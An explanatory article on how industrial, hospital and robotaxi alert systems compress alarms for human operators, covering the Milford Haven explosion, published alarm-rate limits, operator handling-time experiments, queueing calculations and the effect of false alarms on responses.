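# How alerts are compressed for human operators, and what the compression can hide

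## What raw alerts are and how they reach an operator

An alarm is a message that a measured condition may need a person's attention. Refineries, power stations, hospital wards and computer networks depend on alarms. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator's control room, explains that such systems have too many parameters and states for people to watch unaided. "Alarm" is the usual word in plants and hospitals, while "alert" is both the usual word in computing and the general term. The operator is the person who watches the signals and has to act on them.

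Most large systems produce more alerts than any operator can read, so software filters, groups, and ranks them, and reduces them to averages or written summaries, before anyone looks. These are all forms of compression, which is any processing that turns many raw alerts into fewer signals. Compression can help an operator find the alert that matters by removing unimportant ones, but it can also remove the alert that matters. An operator looking at the screen cannot easily tell which has happened.

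### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 a lightning strike upset the process at Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The staff kept the unit running and for five hours faced what the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a barrage of alarms, before a major explosion occurred. The damage cost about £48 million to repair, and the owners paid £200,000 in fines plus costs.

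HSE, the workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, gives the alarm figures. For several hours after the strike, alarms came at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. At 25 a minute, each operator had about five seconds per alarm, including any time spent thinking about what it meant.

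The control system had 2,040 alarms. Even at one alarm every three seconds, operators would have received 3,000 in two and a half hours, so a good part of them were probably repeats.

According to Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload*, the refinery's control system, then state of the art, ranked alarms at five levels: emergency, high, low, "journal" (recorded but not displayed) and "no action". But engineers had configured 87% of the alarms, roughly 1,775, as "high", and many of these were only informative. Operators could therefore tell almost nothing from the label about whether an alarm was critical to safety.

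Meanwhile, liquid was building up in a knock-out vessel, a drum that separates liquid from gas. Several operators failed to identify the build-up, the vessel overfilled, and the explosion followed.

Alarms were only one cause of the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the control system showed one control valve as open when it was shut. A shorter alarm list would have given the operators more time to discover this, but it would not have corrected the reading.

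HSE's three recommendations about alarms were that operators should be able to distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest, that the number of alarms should stay within what an operator can effectively monitor, and that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm. Human Factors 101, by a former inspector, gives the reason for the third. Even if the alarm hardware never fails, a person still has to detect the alarm, diagnose its cause, work out a response and carry it out in time, and people do not do all of that reliably.

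Researchers working for HSE visited 15 chemical and power plants, surveyed 96 control room operators, and concluded in 1998 that the problems at Texaco's Milford Haven site were widespread in industry and preventable. That same year, an accident occurred at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. In a book about the accident, which Human Factors 101 quotes, Andrew Hopkins writes that operators there normally dealt with 300 or 400 alarms a day. Esso's own investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift.

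### Why there are so many alarms

Engineers used to have to be selective about alarms because each one cost money and took up limited space on a panel. An alarm was a light or a horn with its own wiring. Siemens' *Preventing Unplanned Downtime through Alarm Management* puts the cost of a single hardwired alarm at up to $1,000, and the usual number at no more than 30 to 50 per process unit.

Later, plants adopted the distributed control system, or DCS, a network of computers that runs a plant and displays its state on screens. An engineer creates an alarm in a DCS by changing a setting. Vendors introduced these systems in the 1970s. Hollifield (2021), in *The Evolution of Alarm Management*, dates the worldwide conversion of older plants to the 1990s, when plants gained thousands of "free" alarms, often set up with little thought. The Milford Haven operators were using equipment of this generation.

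Once adding an alarm no longer cost money, the number of alarms per operator grew for several reasons. Control Global's *How to succeed at alarm management* (2005) notes that engineers now commonly put six alarms on one measurement, for low, very low, high, very high, deviation from a target and a bad sensor value. At that rate, 2,000 measurements produce 12,000 alarms. Companies also gave each operator a larger share of the plant to look after. Regulators and voluntary programmes required periodic hazard analyses, which tended to end in requests for more alarms. By 2005, according to Control Global, one operator could be responsible for tens of thousands of configured alarms, and hundreds or thousands of them might go off in a short time during an upset.

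Siemens sells control systems, and the Control Global article promotes Matrikon's alarm-management services, so their exact figures deserve some caution. The mechanism doesn't depend on those figures, though. An engineer who adds an alarm gets some protection from being blamed for leaving it out, and it is the operator, not the engineer, who later has to attend to it.

### What counts as an alarm

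Most of this field is governed by two standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, from the engineering consultancy exida, quotes their shared definition, under which an alarm indicates a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Much of what appears on an alarm screen requires no timely response, so it is not an alarm under this definition. A notice that a batch has finished, for example, is only information. exida blames part of the overload on companies that use the alarm list to tell operators everything.

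An alert is actionable if it requires a specific response from the operator within a limited time. Under HSE's guidance, every alarm should have a defined response and should trigger early enough for the operator to carry it out before things get worse.

A nuisance alarm is one that needs no action, because it is false, repeated or already known. For example, if the operator already knows that a pump has stopped, the fourth alarm about low flow downstream is true but still a nuisance. Nuisance alarms take up time, and long exposure to them makes people respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

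An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them, commonly defined as more than ten in ten minutes. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times that rate.

Suppression means keeping an alert off the operator's main display, whether or not anyone can still look it up, though some sources use the word more narrowly. OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions*, from a body that sets data standards for industrial software, uses "suppress" only for the decision that an alarm should not occur, and "shelving" for when an operator temporarily hides an alarm that has become a nuisance. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, lists shelving, suppression by design and out-of-service alarms under separate headings. The broader definition covers all of these because the operator's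 screen looks the same in each case.

### One reading, from sensor to response

When the liquid level in a vessel like the one that overfilled passes 80%, that reading can go through nine stages before a person responds. A small installation may have only four or five of them, and the order can vary.

1. **Measurement.** A sensor turns the level into a number, and every condition that no working sensor covers drops out here.
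2. **Threshold.** Software compares the number with a limit, which removes all readings on the safe side of it, including those that are climbing quickly.
3. **Alert.** The software creates a message such as "vessel level high", and so removes the history of the reading and often how far past the limit it has gone.
4. **Filter.** Rules remove repeats, very brief crossings and alarms that someone has chosen to suppress.
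5. **Group.** Software joins alerts that seem to share a cause, which removes their separate places on the list.
6. **Rank.** Sorting by priority removes, in practice, whatever falls below the point where the operator stops reading.
7. **Score or summary.** A single health figure for the unit, or a few sentences of text, removes the individual alerts behind it.
8. **Display.** The screen removes what does not fit, or what sits on a page that nobody has open.
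9. **Human response.** The operator's own limits remove whatever goes unnoticed or misunderstood, or comes too late to act on.

Information lost early in the chain is hard to recover later. A ranking method cannot promote an alarm that a filter has already deleted. At Milford Haven, no stage after measurement could have shown, from that valve's signal alone, that it was shut.

Real readings fluctuate, so a simple threshold can set off the same alarm repeatedly. The usual remedy is to add a margin, called hysteresis or a deadband. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, a high alarm with threshold *L* and hysteresis *h* becomes active when the reading reaches *L* or more, and clears only when the reading falls below *L* − *h*. Suppose the limit is 80% and the level reads 81, 79, 82, 78, 81 and then 74. Without a margin, the operator gets three alarms.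 With a margin of 5 points, the operator gets one, which starts at 81 and clears at 74, the first reading below 75. The operator loses very little by this. A delay, which makes the software wait some seconds before raising the alarm, has a similar effect but leaves the operator less time to respond if the danger is real. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) gives guidance on choosing both the margin and the delay to reduce nuisance alarms that could impair an operator's understanding of an abnormal situation.

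*OperAItor* also shows why a grouping stage is useful. Its test plant has only 22 alarms, but one equipment fault can set off several at once while the automatic controllers are already at their limits compensating for it. Whoever is in charge should deal with the fault rather than treat each alarm as a separate problem. Acknowledging an alarm records that somebody has responded to the message but changes nothing in the plant.

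The cooling plant of a particle detector at Fermilab, a physics laboratory in the United States, is a working example of the later stages. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes alarms with deadbands, delays and shelving, each of which the staff have classed as critical or non-critical. A critical alarm sends a text to one coordinator's phone and an email to a short list of experts at any hour. It also alerts the laboratory's dispatch office, which has its own list of experts to call. A non-critical alarm that occurs at night waits until business hours. This is a sensible way to let people sleep, but it depends on correct classification. If an engineer has classed a dangerous condition as non-critical, a message about it at night will wait until morning even though every part of the system is working as designed.

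### Overload and concealment

Detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, sorts the results of any alarm into four outcomes.

| | Dangerous condition present | Dangerous condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Engineers usually apply this table to a detector. Safety depends on the whole chain, including the operator, so a miss here is any real condition that never reaches the operator or that the operator does not act on, even if a sensor detected it.

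Misses of this wider kind happen either because the system shows operators too much for them to get to the important alert, or because it never shows them that alert. Showing less makes the first kind of miss less likely but the second more likely.

Milford Haven is the standard case of overload, and HSE documented it in detail. The evidence for concealment is thinner. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) reports on interviews with accelerator operators, who often have to bypass alarms to suit a particular experiment. Several said they had to remember which alarms they had bypassed and had no proper resource to check against. Some kept personal lists. One operator forgot about a bypassed alarm and remembered only on noticing an irregularity in the system. According to the guide, such a slip could cause anything from minor delays to a beam failure.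 This is one anecdote with no reported harm, and we can't judge from it how common the problem is. It does show why cases are scarce, since the operator discovered the missing alarm only by seeing the trouble some other way.

An invented example shows how the risk that a filter discards an important alarm combines with the risk that the operator never reaches it. Suppose 250 alarms arrive in ten minutes, as at Milford Haven, and only one matters. If the operator has time to deal with ten, taken in no particular order, the chance of reaching the important one is 10 in 250, or 4%. A filter that cuts the list to 25, with a 10% risk of discarding the important alarm, raises that chance to 0.9 × 10/25, or 36%. Cutting the list to ten with a 20% risk raises the chance to 80%. Cutting the list to five with a 50% risk lowers the chance to 50%, because the operator had time for ten and gains nothing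 from the shorter list.

Real operators do not choose at random, so the first figure is probably too pessimistic. The least certain part of the calculation is the risk that the filter discards the alarm that matters. Counting the alarms a filter has removed is easy, but finding out whether any of them was important requires someone to read the alarms the filter was meant to spare them.

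## How many alarms one operator can handle

In the example above, the operator had time for ten alarms in ten minutes. Since 1999, the process industries have used that rate as the limit for the minutes after a plant upset. The limit for normal running is one or two alarms in ten minutes. Both limits are older than most of the evidence about them, and whether that evidence supports them depends on how long an alarm takes to deal with and what else the operator has to do.

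### The published limits

The limits come from Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the guide's grades.

ISA-18.2 uses similar values. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield says that about 150 alarms a day (one per ten minutes) are likely to be acceptable and about 300 (two per ten minutes) are the most an operator can manage. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* says the standard limits any single ten-minute period to fewer than ten alarms. EEMUA describes both ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 as aligned with its guide.

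| | Normal running (alarms per ten minutes) | After an upset (alarms per ten minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **EEMUA 191** | Under 1: very likely acceptable. 1 to 2: manageable. 5 to 10: likely over-demanding. Over 10: very likely unacceptable. | Under 10: should be manageable. 20 to 100: hard to cope with. Over 100: definitely excessive. |
| **ISA-18.2** | About 1: likely acceptable. About 2: maximum manageable. | Under 10 in any ten-minute period. |
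| **IEC 62682** | Aligned with EEMUA 191. | Aligned with EEMUA 191. |

EEMUA says fewer than ten alarms after an upset, the most quoted of these numbers, should be manageable but may be difficult if several need a complex response. Hollifield, who sits on ISA's alarm committee, is stricter. He thinks operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

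The limit for normal running is lower because the operator has other work to do then, whereas during an upset most of the job is handling alarms. Hollifield accepts one alarm in ten minutes because an operator can usually deal with it without neglecting other duties.

Experienced people chose these numbers by looking at how many alarms control rooms had and judging how many a good one should have, not by running experiments. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) presented the results of HSE's plant survey, which Reising and Montgomery credit with leading to the EEMUA guide. The survey found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes, five times EEMUA's target. EEMUA describes the guide as the work of alarm-system users, with input from HSE.

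That is a reasonable way to write a guide, but it doesn't show how many alarms a person can handle. Reising and Montgomery called the recommendations aggressive and thought someone needed to confirm that plants could meet them. Companies in their study also complained that the numbers came without context, such as the size of the unit or its level of automation.

The fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) still has one table for the long-term average alarm rate and another for major upsets. It also has target rates for alarms of each priority and classifies alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) lists the changes as a new structure, terminology that matches the latest standards, and new material on remote sites. The list includes no new rate limits, which is weak evidence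 that the old ones are unchanged.

### Alarm rates in real control rooms

Reising and Montgomery checked whether anyone was meeting the limits. They worked with the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, whose members supplied 90 monthly data sets from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. A console here means the part of a plant that one operator normally runs.

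The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third averaged less than one, and roughly another quarter were in the "manageable" range. The target for normal running is therefore demanding but achievable.

The peaks were far worse. No console stayed within ten alarms per ten minutes throughout. Two came close and never went above 20. The other 35 all had periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 of the 37, or 65%, went above 100 at least once. At that rate, EEMUA's guide expects the operator to stop using the alarm system altogether. (Chemical Processing attributes the finding about 31 to 50 alarms to HSE, but it comes from this study.)

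The averages include shutdowns and upsets, so they overstate the rate in normal running. But companies mostly sent data from their better consoles, which were the ones that had data to send, so the averages probably understate the rate across the industry. We don't know which error is larger. The researchers also didn't record when upsets happened, so the two best consoles may have been measured in months with few upsets.

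An acceptable average alarm rate can hide periods when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. Hollifield imagines a week that averages 0.96 alarms per ten minutes, just inside the target. That week includes two floods, one with 118 alarms in 40 minutes and the other with 134 in 30 minutes. If the operator can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, 182 of the 252 alarms in those floods exceed the operator's capacity.

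Reising and Montgomery also looked for what distinguished the consoles with low average alarm rates. Rates were lower where staff had reviewed more of the alarms one by one and kept or removed each for a stated reason, where the automatic control was more sophisticated, and where staff often checked which alarms went off most. Rates were higher where more alarms stayed active for long periods and, oddly, where staff checked the average rate more often. The researchers take the last result to mean that monitoring achieves little unless someone acts on it, but it could also be that staff check a console more often when it is already causing problems. Their statistical model explained only about half of the variation in average rates.

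One site in the study cut its average alarm rate to about 6% of the original in under three years, even though the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20% during the first part of that work. The number of configured alarms is evidently a poor guide to how often alarms go off, since a few badly configured ones can produce most of the activations.

Other industries have the same problem. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports on data that Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, collected from 11 ships over more than 2,000 days. Fewer than half of the ships met the recommended benchmark.

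### How long one alarm takes

A limit on the number of alarms makes sense only alongside a handling time, the time an operator takes from noticing an alarm to finishing the response.

Reising and Montgomery recount how Reising and two other colleagues estimated in 2004 how many alarms one operator can handle. They studied video of operators responding to upsets in a realistic training simulator, and recorded how often each type of behaviour occurred and how long it took. They found that operators spent an average of about 49 seconds on each alarm. Earlier research on mental workload had suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. At that limit, an operator needs about 61 seconds per alarm, and so can handle about ten alarms in ten minutes.

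This is the best support for the upset limit, and it appeared five years after the limit did. The researchers knew which number they were checking, and the 80% rule is only a rule of thumb, so the close match calls for some caution.

Another estimate came out of a rail accident. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal near Paddington station in London and collided with a high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people. The judge who led the inquiry criticised a signaller for taking 18 seconds to respond to the alarm. In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) asked whether that was slow. They collected 13 studies of alarm response from aviation, nuclear power and process control, and worked out the shortest and longest times for each stage of a response.

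| Stage | Shortest (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledging it | 1 | 7 |
| Analysing it | 2 | 6 |
| Investigating the cause | 6 | 30 |
| Correcting the problem | 7 | 45 |
| **Total** | **17** | **90** |

The figures for different stages come from different studies, so the totals don't describe any one task. Only six of the studies timed people until they completed a correction, and most of those times were between 20 and 60 seconds. The estimate of 49 seconds is within that range.

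Noticing and acknowledging take up only 10% to 12% of the total time. Stanton and Baber modelled the signaller's task step by step and got 19 seconds. They judged the actual time of 18 seconds commendable. Pressing the acknowledge key added no time in the model, because the signaller could do it while still reading and thinking. We can therefore learn little about how quickly operators deal with alarms from a log of how quickly they acknowledge them.

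The average also covers very different alarms. Hollifield compares a stopped pump with a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. When the pump stops, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. The tank level may be high because an inlet is flowing too fast, an outlet is flowing too slowly, or several flows are slightly off at once. The operator has to compare the trends in all six flows with what they should be at that moment, and might handle only a few such alarms in an hour.

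### The Louisiana experiments

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and control-system vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test the limits directly.

In the first experiment, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. They were students of engineering and construction management, according to a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research. The volunteers faced 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, and did each count twice, once with a chronological list and once with a list grouped by priority.

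Response times did not differ across rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20, the students were significantly slower, though less so with the grouped list. They spent less time on low-priority alarms to keep up with the high-priority ones. So novices' performance starts to fall somewhere between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes. But each run lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, a far larger share than in a well-designed plant.

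The second experiment dealt with some of these weaknesses. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs. The rates were 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, with 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, the split that EEMUA and ISA suggest.

The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms, and at 30 a backlog began to form. Like the students, the professionals let the low-priority alarms wait.

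Operators used only the time-ordered list at 15 alarms and only the grouped list at 30, so comparing those two rates mixes the effect of the rate with the effect of the list. Operators were slightly faster on average with the grouped list, though, so the change of list probably didn't cause the slowdown.

Most of the professionals (80%) preferred the grouped list, but it gave them no statistically significant advantage. Chemical Processing suggests this is because they had so few urgent alarms to find. Only 5% of their alarms were high priority, which is one or two at 30 alarms per ten minutes, while the students had three or more even at ten alarms per ten minutes. Grouping may help only when the list contains many urgent alarms.

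The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. The two groups performed about the same at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. An operator's performance on a quiet shift is therefore a poor measure of their skill.

Experienced operators coped with 20 or 25 alarms in ten minutes, for an hour at a time, when they had nothing else to do. These results make the published limits look cautious, but the researchers deliberately left out phone calls, paperwork and routine control to find the upper limit. The article in Chemical Processing argues that a target for alarm rates means little unless it specifies the operator's other work. The responses were also quick, at 19 to 26 seconds. Whether a limit of ten alarms is cautious or about right depends mostly on whether a plant's alarms each take 20 seconds or 50 to handle.

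### Load and waiting time

The calculation behind this is short. An operator's load is the share of time that alarms take up, and it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time:

load = alarms per second × seconds per alarm

Ten alarms of 49 seconds each need 490 seconds of work. Ten minutes has 600 seconds, so the load is 490/600, or 82%.

This seems to leave some room, and it would if the alarms arrived evenly, one a minute. In practice some arrive together, and the later ones have to wait. The simplest model of a queue has alarms arriving at random, handling times that vary randomly around an average, and one operator who takes the alarms in order. The average wait before the operator starts on an alarm is then:

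wait = handling time × load / (1 − load)

When ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, the average alarm waits 49 × 0.817 / 0.183, or about 220 seconds, before the operator starts on it.

| Alarms per ten minutes | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 16% | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 41% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 82% | 220 seconds |
| 12 | 98% | 40 minutes |
| 13 | 106% | grows without limit |

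Going from 10 alarms to 12 every ten minutes adds a fifth to the work and makes the average wait 11 times as long. The 40-minute average wait would take many hours to build up, so a single ten-minute burst of 12 alarms would not produce it. But an operator at 98% load has almost no spare time to clear any backlog, and at 13 alarms the operator can never catch up. At Milford Haven, one person would have needed nearly four hours to handle the 275 alarms of the last 11 minutes at 49 seconds each.

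The table also helps explain the limit for normal running. At two alarms per ten minutes, the operator gets to each one within about ten seconds on average and has 84% of the time left for other work.

The exact waits depend on the assumptions. If every alarm took exactly 49 seconds, the average wait at ten alarms would halve to about 110 seconds. In real floods, alarms come in clusters, which makes waits longer. Operators can shorten waits by dealing with several alarms from one cause together. They also take urgent alarms out of turn, as both groups in Louisiana did. This shortens the wait for urgent alarms but lengthens it for the others, and it works only if the priorities are right.

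We can't use the Louisiana response times directly in this calculation, because a response time is usually measured from the moment the alarm appears and so includes any time the alarm waited while the operator was busy with another. If the 26 seconds at the highest rate had been handling time alone, the 30 alarms arriving every 600 seconds would have needed 780 seconds of work, and about 40 alarms would have been waiting by the end of the hour. Response times would then have averaged several minutes instead of 26 seconds, unless the average left out alarms that nobody answered.

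In the simple queue model, a response time of 19 seconds at 15 alarms implies about 13 seconds of handling, and 26 seconds at 30 alarms implies about 11. If the model is right, the professionals worked no more slowly at the higher rate, but their alarms waited longer. Chemical Processing instead attributes the longer response time to operators having to spend more time assessing new alarms. The published averages can't show which explanation is right. The 49-second estimate is closer to pure handling time because the researchers calculated it from the lengths of separate behaviours.

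### Seven, plus or minus two

Some vendors give a much simpler answer. In its marketing page *Tens, hundreds or thousands?*, the control-system maker ABB says a human mind can deal with at most "seven, give or take two" alarms in any ten minutes, and attributes this to research.

The page doesn't name the research, but the phrase comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who discussed two kinds of task. In one, people had to identify tones or other stimuli that varied in a single respect, such as pitch, and could reliably tell apart about seven. In the other, people heard a list of items, such as digits, and could immediately repeat back about seven. Miller also showed that the memory limit applies to "chunks", or familiar units, and suspected that the two sevens matched by coincidence.

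In 2001 another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, reviewed later work and lowered the estimate to about four items for people who can't rehearse the items or group them into larger chunks.

Memory span is how much a person can hold in mind at one moment, and neither paper measured how many tasks people can complete in ten minutes. An operator who finishes with one alarm before the next arrives needs to hold only one in mind, and the alarm list stays on the screen anyway. The Louisiana results also contradict the claim, since the students showed no slowdown at ten alarms and the professionals handled 20.

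Memory limits probably matter in control rooms, for instance when an operator leaves one diagnosis half finished to start another. They could restrict how many unsolved problems one person can keep track of, which is a different quantity from alarms per ten minutes. ABB's number is close to EEMUA's limit of ten, but Miller's experiments don't explain why.

### One person and many machines

People who supervise robots or drones face a similar problem, except that the requests come from machines that need help. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can run:

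fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work alone again. If a robot can run for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

Ten robots that each need one minute of help in every ten put the operator's load at 100%. The operator can keep up only if no two robots need help at the same time. If two do, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

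Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies human supervision of drones, and her colleagues corrected for this by adding waiting time to the interaction time. Waiting time includes time spent in the queue and the time before the operator notices that a robot needs help. If each robot in the example waits two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from ten to four, or 9/(1 + 2) + 1.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance agents are on duty at once for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some of the fleet will be off the road at any given time.

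When a Waymo vehicle is unsure about something, it sends a request to a shared pool, and an available agent answers it. Agents don't watch over particular vehicles, so it would be wrong to infer a fan-out of 43. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an interaction typically lasts seconds, and that the driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

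To calculate the agents' load, we would need to know how often vehicles ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. The staffing figure gives only a rough upper limit on how often vehicles can ask. If each request took 30 seconds, which is a guess, an agent covering 43 vehicles would be fully busy when each vehicle asked for help about once every 21 minutes.

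An average like this also fails when many vehicles need help for the same reason. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late enough to add to the congestion. This was effectively an alarm flood, and one could not have predicted it from the company's normal ratio of staff to vehicles. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

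Companies can prepare for such spikes by adding staff or reducing the number of requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. The nearest equivalent in a refinery is to shut the unit down, which the staff at Milford Haven did not do in time.

### Too few alarms

Every published limit is a maximum. A console with one alarm in four hours would meet all of them, but its operator might not be ready when that alarm came.

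Thornburg, Peterse and Liu ran an experiment in a simulated nuclear control room, described in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*. Each of 36 participants monitored a reactor for four hours and had to respond to a single alarm by following written procedures. The alarm came after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. Only half of the participants could use the internet, phones and books while they waited.

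| Quiet time before the alarm | Cleared the alarm | Time left in the session |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2.5 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 7 of 12 (58%) | 1.5 hours |
| 3.5 hours | 4 of 12 (33%) | 30 minutes |

The last row exaggerates the effect, because many people in that group probably ran out of time. The researchers had designed the procedures to take about 20 minutes, but the people who succeeded needed 51 minutes on average. The drop from 92% to 58% is harder to attribute to lack of time, because the middle group had an hour and a half to finish, but it is a difference of only four people.

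Distraction had a clearer effect. Fourteen of the 18 people without phones or internet cleared the alarm, compared with eight of the 18 who had them. But many of the people without them still looked away from the screen and around the laboratory. Across the whole experiment, participants spent about 49% of the time looking only at the main display.

The participants were novices with an average age of 22.6 and 10 to 15 minutes of training, and the researchers suspected that the procedures were confusing. Trained reactor operators would surely have done better overall, but an experiment with novices can't show whether they would also get worse after a longer quiet period. During the four hours, participants had to answer a question every 20 minutes and record readings every 30, but these small tasks did not keep all of them ready for the alarm.

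## How false alarms change the way operators respond

The one alarm in the reactor experiment was real. In most control rooms and hospitals, many alarms are false, and operators learn from experience how much attention an alarm deserves. What they learn depends on both how rare the danger is and how good the detector is.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, which is its base rate. A detector catches 99% of the real cases (its hit rate) but also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 checks, we would expect these results:

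| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| **No alarm** | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2%. This share is the alarm's predictive value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

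The chance that an alarm is real is the chance that a check finds the condition and sounds the alarm, divided by the chance that a check sounds the alarm for any reason. Here that is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 1.9%.

A perfect hit rate would hardly help, since still only 100 of 5,095 alarms, or about 2%, would be true. The false-alarm rate matters far more because there are 999 normal checks for every dangerous one. For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms must be no more common than hits, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% (0.00099 / 0.999).

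| False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Engineers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, but the detector then misses more real cases.

False alarms become more frequent as detectors are added. Suppose 100 detectors each give a false alarm in 1% of checks, independently of one another. The chance that none of them gives a false alarm in one round is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average is one per round. If a round takes a minute, the operator gets about ten false alarms every ten minutes. Even with nothing wrong, that would use up the whole published limit for the period after an upset.

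Real detectors often share a sensor or react to the same disturbance, so their false alarms tend to come in clusters. Fewer rounds contain a false alarm than if the detectors were independent, but the rounds that have one tend to have several.

### How people answer unreliable alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people's responses to alarms change with predictive value. Students running a simulated chemical plant did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% for every student. The researchers changed only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% to about 82%,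 which raised the predictive value from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them.

Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, three answered nearly all, and 16 answered some and ignored some. The averages at the lower predictive values suggested that people were matching their response rate to the alarm's reliability, for instance by answering about 30% of alarms when 30% were true. Earlier experiments by James Bliss and colleagues had found that most people did this, but here even the 16 students with mixed responses mostly answered rather more often than matching would predict.

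Matching is a poor strategy when every error carries the same penalty, as it did here. When 30% of alarms are true, a person who answers 30% of them at random is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while a person who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. So the students who stopped answering their alarms acted sensibly under the experiment's payoffs.

In a plant or hospital, missing a real alarm can do far more harm than responding to a false one. Even if only 2% of alarms are real, answering every alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless response. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators be required to respond every time when they can't check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots are already required to do this for collision warnings.

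In the other three experiments, students could look at the raw data behind an alarm before deciding, but this took time away from their other work.

| Experiment | Students | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| No way to check | 56 | Ignored |
| Checking took about 8 seconds | 80 | Checked |
| Checking took about 14 seconds | 60 | Checked |
| Checking possible, with an extra task to do | 60 | Ignored |

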